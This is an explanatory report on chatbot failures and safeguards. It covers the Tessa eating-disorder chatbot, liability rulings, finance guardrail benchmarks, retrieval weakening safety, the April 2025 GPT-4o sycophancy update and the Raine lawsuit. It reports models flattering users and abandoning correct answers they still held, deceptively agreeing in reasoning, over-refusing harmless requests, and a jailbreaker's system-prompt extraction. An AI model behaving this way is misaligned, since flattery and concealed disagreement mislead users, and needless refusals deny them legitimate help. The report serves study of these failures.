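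Their paper appeared in January 2022, and NEDA put Tessa on its website the next month. Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA without charge, made a much bigger change than any the researchers had made. It added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered this. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would never have agreed. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes her as saying that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She also quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had produced the advice, so even the vendor seems to have been unsure for a while what it was running.

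The people using Tessa were changing too. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the human service and "pivot" to automated help, including Tessa. Thompson later denied that the chatbot was a replacement, but news of the closure drew many new visitors to it, some of whom came to test it. The researchers had excluded anyone who already had an eating disorder from the trial, so it offered little evidence about how even the old scripts would affect such people, and none about the new feature.

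Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, was one of those visitors. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a daily calorie deficit. She recognised the advice from Weight Watchers, which she had attended at age ten. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than a day after she sent the charity screenshots.

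Similar advice appears in many diet guides, so a filter for harmful content would probably pass it. The harm depended on who was asking. Small models, at least, still handle this badly. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that combined a context, such as having anorexia, with a request, such as a meal plan. A clinician on the team rated 268 answers from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. She judged up to about 30% of the answers to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% in risky contexts. None of the three models consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe. The models are small and dated, so the figures may not apply to the best current ones.

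Cass had safeguards. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that the company fixed reported flaws in under an hour. None of these helped until someone noticed and reported a flaw. There had also been earlier warnings. In October 2022, for example, another charity's director had sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks. Cass and the researchers still disagree about who wrote that line.

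Retesting after the vendor's change would have addressed the failure most directly. NEDA could have required its approval for every new version and had clinicians test each one by asking it questions before it went live. The 60 hours that the researchers spent in six months give a rough idea of the work involved, though a model that writes new text needs more review than a fixed script. Even 60 hours may have seemed like a lot to a charity that paid nothing for its chatbot.

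Software can do some of this work. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) tested protections on a small model, using 50 invented requests for unsafe diet content and 50 harmless ones.

| Protection | Unsafe requests blocked, of 50 | Time | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0× | 1.4× |
| List of banned words and number patterns | 26 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
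| Separate model call to judge each draft | 50 | 1.2× | 2.1× |
| Answer and safety verdict in a single call | 50 | 1.2× | 1.5× |

The system prompt, the protection operators try first, stopped fewer than a quarter of the unsafe requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 50, so the perfect scores lower down don't show that those methods can tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. Reddy and Reddy recorded how many harmless requests each method blocked but did not report the numbers. On an eating disorder service, wrong blocks would turn away people who mention calories because they are frightened of them.

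Researchers in this field have continued to build chatbots from prewritten replies. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one such chatbot for people awaiting treatment. Generated text may also be manageable. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial of a generative version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, in which reviewers read all the generated text afterwards and found no failures of the technical guardrails. Unlike NEDA, the people running that trial knew which version their users had.

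### Who is liable for a chatbot's statements

Several courts have since reached the same result as Rivers. The most detailed reasoning comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, which ruled on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked, the company's chatbot had said that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they are not. It also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has posted the judgment, sued under the law against unfair competition.

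Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It added that its supplier had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web texts, which were correct, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The judges held that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communication that the company controlled. They based this on how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, by instructing the chatbot to reply neutrally and adding a filter that suppressed the word *Facharzt*, German for a medical specialist. An operator that can add a guardrail after a complaint will find it hard to argue that it had no control beforehand.

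That filter is also crude. Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles, and banning the word would also suppress true answers about them.

The court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not stand. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada decisions together as a possible move towards strict liability, under which an operator is liable however careful it was. That fits Hamm better than Air Canada. Under the German rule, the statement had to be misleading and likely to affect a customer's decision, whereas Moffatt also had to prove carelessness. An airline that had tested its chatbot properly might have won, though Rivers did not say how much testing would be enough.

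German judges have applied similar reasoning beyond customer service. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false public statement that an association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. That court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, much as Rivers had (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

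China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case described in *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026). A chatbot had invented a university campus and, when the user challenged it, promised him compensation. The court treated the output as a service, not as a product with liability of its own. The setting also differed, since the user had asked an AI developer's chatbot about someone else's university, while Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's own fares.

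DLA Piper knew of no comparable American decision as of June 2026. However, California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

Some operators pay without going to court. In 2026 the chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car. It had used the amount he still owed on the car as the purchase price. The Drive reported that the dealership honoured the offer after CBC News contacted it. According to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026), the dealership now leaves such transactions to its staff.

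## Testing general-purpose guardrails in financial services

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four open, general-purpose guardrail models on questions and answers from financial AI systems. With their standard settings, the guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the questions that broke the rules. Nearly all the researchers work at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to the financial industry.

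### A list of risks for finance

The team first wrote its own list of 14 risk categories. It had three kinds of business in mind: firms that invest money for clients, firms such as brokers that arrange trades, and technology vendors that supply both. Some categories, such as offensive language and discrimination, resemble those on general lists. Others come from financial rules:

- Confidential disclosure: a user asks which unannounced products a company will release next year.
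- Impartiality: the system says whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, forecasts its price, or recommends a broker. A firm that doesn't sell advice could become an adviser by accident if its chatbot does this.
- Misconduct: the system helps someone trade on non-public information, manipulate a price or pay a bribe.

Two categories are placeholders, one for the law of a particular country and one for the needs of a particular product. The list covers only risks that show up in the text itself, so it leaves out the danger that many firms relying on the same model will make the same mistake at the same time.

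The test data came from four red-teaming events in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make question-answering systems break the rules. The systems based their answers on retrieved material such as news and company filings. The events produced 10,400 questions, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 answers, of which 772 were unsafe. At least three trained annotators voted on the label for most of the questions and answers. Finance experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

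The four guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS, and Google's ShieldGemma. Each is a language model further trained to classify text using a list of forbidden categories in its prompt. Gehrmann and colleagues ran each guardrail twice, first with its own list and then with a prompt expanded to cover the financial categories.

| Guardrail and prompt | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions blocked |
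|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, own list | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, own list | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS, own list | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma, own list | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

The expanded prompt helped ShieldGemma most, but it also made it block about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions, which would make it unusable at work. Llama Guard caught fewer violations with the expanded prompt than without it.

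Some of these misses are to be expected, because the financial list forbids irrelevant questions such as "Should I quit my job?", which general guardrails aren't designed to stop. But the guardrails also did badly on violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, which they were built to catch. Using their own lists, they flagged only 23% to 46% of the questions in that category. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94 on its developers' test and 0.34 on this one. Definitions differ somewhat between the two tests, but Gehrmann and colleagues don't think that explains most of the drop.

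Llama Guard 3, using its own list of hazard categories, caught 32% of the financial-advice violations, and ShieldGemma caught almost none. Nearly every set-up failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks large American companies.

These guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer models do better. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived a test of 1,020 question-and-answer pairs from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and three financial experts labelled the pairs. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 24 out of 100 on questions and 29 on answers. The best scores by any general guardrail were 52 and 73, from two different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, scored 74 and 64. A small model that the team trained on financial rules scored 90 and 85. In 2.9% of the pairs, a harmless question led to an answer that broke the rules,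 so a firm that checks only customers' questions will miss some violations.

### Why the same sentence can be lawful or unlawful

A general filter classifies only the text it receives, but whether financial advice is lawful depends heavily on facts outside the text, such as who is speaking and what they owe the listener. For example, a classifier that receives only the sentence "I'd start with low-cost index funds" has to label it the same way whether it comes from a cousin or a broker. From a cousin, it is a friendly remark. In the United States, a broker who says it to an ordinary client must be acting in that client's best interest, and the broker's communications must be fair and balanced and give the client a sound basis for evaluating the facts. An investment adviser owes a stricter duty of care and loyalty.

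Suppose three people ask an AI system about shares in Northfield Bakeries, a fictional company, and all get the same answer: "Yes, buy. The shares are cheap and next week's results should be strong."

In the first case, a student is using a general chatbot. The most relevant standard is from the AILuminate benchmark, which, according to Gehrmann and colleagues, allows specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer. The answer fails without one, but would pass if it said that it isn't professional advice. This standard has no legal force.

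Suppose a journalist asks the same question in a research tool supplied by a technology vendor. The tool should block the answer under the impartiality category because the answer recommends a purchase and makes a forecast, and a vendor that acts like an investment firm may be directly regulated as one. The tool could instead offer last year's profits and the date of the results.

The third person is a client of a brokerage, so the broker's duties apply. The answer mentions no risks and takes no account of the client's savings or debts, and a disclaimer wouldn't fix either omission. The brokerage could still recommend the shares if its answer covered both points, because recommending investments can be part of a broker's business. But if the brokerage had non-public information about next week's results, the recommendation might also amount to insider trading.

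Making one filter stricter or looser can't produce all three verdicts, because the journalist's tool must never recommend a share, while the brokerage may do so if it meets conditions that don't apply to the student's chatbot.

The assistant in Slack, the workplace messaging service, declines to name a user's most unproductive coworker and may suggest another question. This rule would make little sense in most other products. Asking a football club's chatbot who scored the fewest goals, for example, would be harmless. AILuminate's twelve hazard categories don't cover ranking colleagues. Privacy comes closest, but the question about coworkers reveals nothing private. Slack gives administrators three settings for its content filters. The default is meant to block familiar hazards such as hate speech, sexual content and attacks on the prompt. The strictest also aims to block "targeted employee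 profiling", which includes information about performance and protected characteristics. Administrators can also switch these filters off, partly because they sometimes block legitimate work such as searching for security information, but Slack's other protections stay on.

Medicine and law have similar problems. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned American codes of conduct for doctors and lawyers, and an international one for investment professionals, into 2,635 requests that a model should refuse. One asks how to hide losses from clients without breaking reporting laws. Of the 19 models tested, strong general-purpose ones met basic expectations, but models specialised for a profession often failed. Training a model on a profession's knowledge evidently doesn't teach it the profession's ethics. The test measures the models' own refusals, without separate guardrails, and a model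 that refused everything would get a perfect score. *TenetBench* (2026) does this kind of testing in Russian, with items tied to individual clauses of professional codes.

### The cost of separate rules

One objection is that every industry, country and product would need its own guardrail, and that more rules mean more wrong blocks. Suppose a firm runs 35 checks, one for each of the detailed violation types in Dou and colleagues' list, and each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, a harmless message passes all 35 with probability 0.995³⁵, or about 84%, so the firm would block roughly one harmless message in six.

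Building the checks also takes a lot of work. Dou and colleagues trained their model on almost 500,000 examples, and it covers only one country's rules as they stood when the team collected them. Dong and colleagues add that a guardrail's requirements can conflict, so someone has to decide which to prioritize.

Since 2025 several developers have tried to reduce these costs with guardrail models that read a written policy each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how they differ from traditional classifiers. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy, not from the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. The newer model takes in both the policy and the message, and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. A brokerage could change a paragraph of its policy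 and apply the new rule the same day.

Gehrmann and colleagues had tried something similar by expanding the guardrails' prompts, with poor results. *SingGuard* (2026) offers a likely reason. Guardrails trained on one fixed list tend to learn to label a text by how it looks, so they may give little weight to new rules in the prompt. The remedy is to train on the same text under several policies, changing the correct label each time, so that the model can't rely on the text's appearance alone and has to use the policy.

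Training on varied policies seems to help. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a training set with 40,000 policies and a separate test of 543 conversations. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 13.1% on the test, even when given the policy as a custom category. The team's 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI.

OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading model is too slow and costly to run on everything. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages need a careful reading. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) speeds up the reasoning itself by compressing it into ten internal steps that the model never writes out as words. Its guardrail averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a comparable model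 that reasons in text. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree, so that the guardrail first finds the rules that apply and then judges the text against those. For agents, a separate permission check cut the average review time per task from 4.80 seconds to 1.33, with no policy violations observed.

Choosing the relevant rules first is also the best way to reduce over-blocking, because not all 35 checks have to run on every message. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets an operator set the active categories and the sensitivity for each request. The ban on recommending shares could then apply to the journalist's tool but not to the brokerage.

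Accuracy remains the weak point. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, when given several policies at once, judged 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than these models.

Extra training may therefore be worth the money for a firm with a few crucial rules, and it need not require many human labels. Dou and colleagues adapted their model to ten unfamiliar policy documents by having it write its own practice questions. Its F1 on 100 forbidden questions rose from 68 to 94, which works out to catching 88 of them instead of 52. The test included no harmless questions, so it can't show whether the extra training also caused more wrong blocks.

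### Retrieved documents can make a model less safe

Financial assistants usually base their answers on retrieved documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a companion study by researchers at Bloomberg and two universities, reports that this can weaken the model's safety training.

Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Claude and GPT. Each model answered first from its own knowledge and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. It made little difference whether the models could use only those paragraphs or could also add their own knowledge. The researchers used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given the paragraphs. The share of unsafe answers from Llama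 3 8B, which had refused almost every question without them, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
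| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma's low figures are misleading. It refused 22% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it often failed to find the information.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and saw two patterns. Some models put harmless facts to harmful use, such as one that turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own training, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarising sources because it mostly uses questions without documents attached.

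A later experiment supports only part of this account. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and controlled which Wikipedia articles each one saw. All five were least safe when an article contained the harmful answer. When the articles covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or less often, one was slightly worse, and only Qwen 2.5 7B became much less safe. Irrelevant articles made every model safer, so longer prompts alone can't explain the loss of safety.

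The two studies may disagree partly because of how they define a safe document. An and colleagues counted a passage as unsafe only if two automated judges both flagged it, so some of their "safe" passages may have contained useful pieces of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three guardrail models as judges and found only moderate agreement between most pairs. The exact percentages in either study are therefore less reliable than the direction of the change.

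An and colleagues also found that most prompts that reliably jailbroke Llama 3 8B on its own failed when documents were attached. An operator who tests only the bare model may worry about attacks that fail once documents are attached, and may miss ordinary questions that then get a harmful answer.

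## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and failed in use

An operator can have a rule for how a model should behave without having a test for whether the model follows it. By April 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. Yet on 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

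The updated model paid users silly compliments. More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How OpenAI made the update

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result. Training started from a base model and used the same two steps as the first ChatGPT. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and the second was reinforcement learning. In the second step, several reward signals scored each answer on whether it was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The final behaviour depended on how much weight each signal had.

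The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one about the café. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 75% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.725 to 0.60. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a moderate change in how the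 signals are weighted can make occasional flattery habitual.

Testing each change separately may not be enough. With the same numbers, two changes that each moved a quarter of the weight towards users' approval would look harmless alone, because the honest answer would still win, but together they would reverse the result. In OpenAI's early assessment, its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

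### The review before release

OpenAI put each candidate through four kinds of review. The results below come from OpenAI's account and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
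| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use, judged by staff who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of real users | Users preferred it and were likelier to return each day |

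None of these reviews measured sycophancy. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked especially for reports of harm that occurs when nobody is attacking the system. More than two years later, the safety tests that could block a release still dealt mostly with attackers. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

The A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, was a poor check for this fault. It measured users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. More participants wouldn't have helped, because the flattery wasn't a rare failure that a small test would miss. The test users received it and liked it. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in experiments, published in Science, where people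 discussed real conflicts in their lives. Sycophantic AI left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but more eager to use the model again.

Accounts of what the expert testers reported differ somewhat. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI's managers had a warning that was not quantified, along with good scores and happy test users. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

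In his commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had disliked an update that then turned out fine, and a company that blocked a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little.

The lack of a sycophancy score is harder to excuse, because tests for sycophancy already existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces its measurement back to early automated tests by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of its release process. Steven Adler, a former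 safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from those the company wanted.

### The patch and the rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints began at once. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the model.

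Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. The old and new versions are known only because a jailbreaker extracted them. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), Willison showed that the old prompt had included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed the model to be honest and direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old wording had not caused the problem.

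A new system prompt is the quickest repair an operator has, because it needs no retraining and can apply to every new message. It is also a weak repair, because the patch instructed the model to behave differently but left unchanged the weights that training had pushed toward flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on a later model, states that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does.

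On Monday 28 April OpenAI therefore began a rollback, replacing the new weights with those of an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back overnight, and paying users were to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Rolling back an update removes all its faults but restores any faults in the previous version. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

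Even so, OpenAI repaired the model quickly, and it could not have done so for everyone if it had published the weights. A laboratory can also shelve a bad model easily, but it might not have learned what was wrong with this one, because only a service receives hundreds of complaints from the public.

But live signals don't catch flattery reliably, because people who enjoy being agreed with rarely complain about it. Users exposed the April version within days because its flattery was absurd enough to post as a joke. The milder March version had been live for about a month and stayed in use.

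Discovering the problem in use meant exposing many people to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. As an illustration, if one in a thousand of them made a serious decision on its advice that week, that would be 500,000 decisions, all pushed in the same direction, and restoring the old model would not reverse any of them.

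### Whether a content filter could have caught it

An ordinary content filter would almost certainly have passed these replies. "Your idea has potential" contains no slurs, private data or dangerous instructions, and it may even be true. If a model calls 90 out of 100 business plans brilliant, something is wrong with the model, but a filter that checks one reply at a time cannot determine which of the 90 plans deserved the praise.

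Some sycophancy shows up only when someone compares replies. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy, tested models with each side of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, whichever side was asking got a reply that it was not in the wrong. Each reply might be defensible alone, but they can't both be right. Testers can check for this before release by asking from both sides, whereas a live service normally receives only one person's account.

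A check designed for sycophancy could work better than a general filter, especially if it measures the degree of sycophancy rather than giving a pass or fail. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, argues that pass/fail safety measures hide a range of user-pleasing behaviour, and instead scored 8,830 responses from Gemini models on five-point scales. OpenAI later built an automated sycophancy score too. Such a check would probably have caught the most extravagant replies in April 2025. But if a model flatters people in a large share of its answers, replacing the model is simpler than blocking or rewriting those answers. The score is more useful as a test before release and as a monitor on a sample of live conversations.

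### What OpenAI changed

In its most important change, OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, OpenAI should have delayed the April update. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and in October 2025 its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

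OpenAI planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April changes properly because it expected them to be minor. Outsiders need such notices because a model's behaviour can change while the programming interface stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, tested the same interface two months apart and found completely reversed behaviour.

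One promised remedy is less convincing. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, because short-term feedback had misled it. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to come back to the model that flattered them. If OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return, it could still end up rewarding flattery, though more slowly.

### Whether sycophancy has fallen since

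OpenAI's own figures show a large improvement with GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of realistic conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar score is unsurprising. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

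Independent results are mixed, partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models had largely stopped giving up correct answers when users challenged them, but they matched their praise to the user's stated preference more strongly than in the original study. The second behaviour is closer to what went wrong in April 2025.

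Even the first looks worse in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 questions, each rested on a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in another set of 100, each rested on a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model being tested ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype as true.

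| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users would argue this long, and the figures for false facts include a few cases (2% to 8%) in which the model didn't give the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. The ranking may therefore be unreliable, but the rise with length appears in every row, and a release test of one or two turns would miss most of that rise.

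Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so ignorance doesn't explain these failures. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the error, but the reply left the correction out.

A study by University College London for UNESCO is harder to reconcile with Queen and Zou's result. In one of its experiments, all 15 models eventually abandoned correct facts about the climate when users objected, and eight in ten of those reversals came at the first mild objection, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. The choice of models and questions may explain the difference. The large developers now measure sycophancy themselves, but Google's newest Gemini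 model missed the score Google had set for a well-balanced system, according to a November 2026 report carried by Bulgarian national television, BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*.

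## ChatGPT and users in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. He had used ChatGPT since September, at first for schoolwork and later to talk about his distress. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with claims including wrongful death, product liability and negligence. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of several dozen suits over ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis.

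### What the family alleges

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages and images for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. In the Raine family's *First Amended Complaint*, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues allege that this software flagged 377 messages in Raine's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the software never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT's memory held Raine's age and the same product would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book.

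Edelson and colleagues also allege that OpenAI loosened its written rules to keep people using the product. In the lawyers' account, ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change or quit the conversation, though also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language.

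The family wants damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the changes include mandatory age checks, parental controls, and an automatic end to any conversation in which methods of self-harm come up.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said Raine had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The complaint itself quotes him saying these thoughts began when he was about 11. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he reported being ignored by people around him when he reached out to them.

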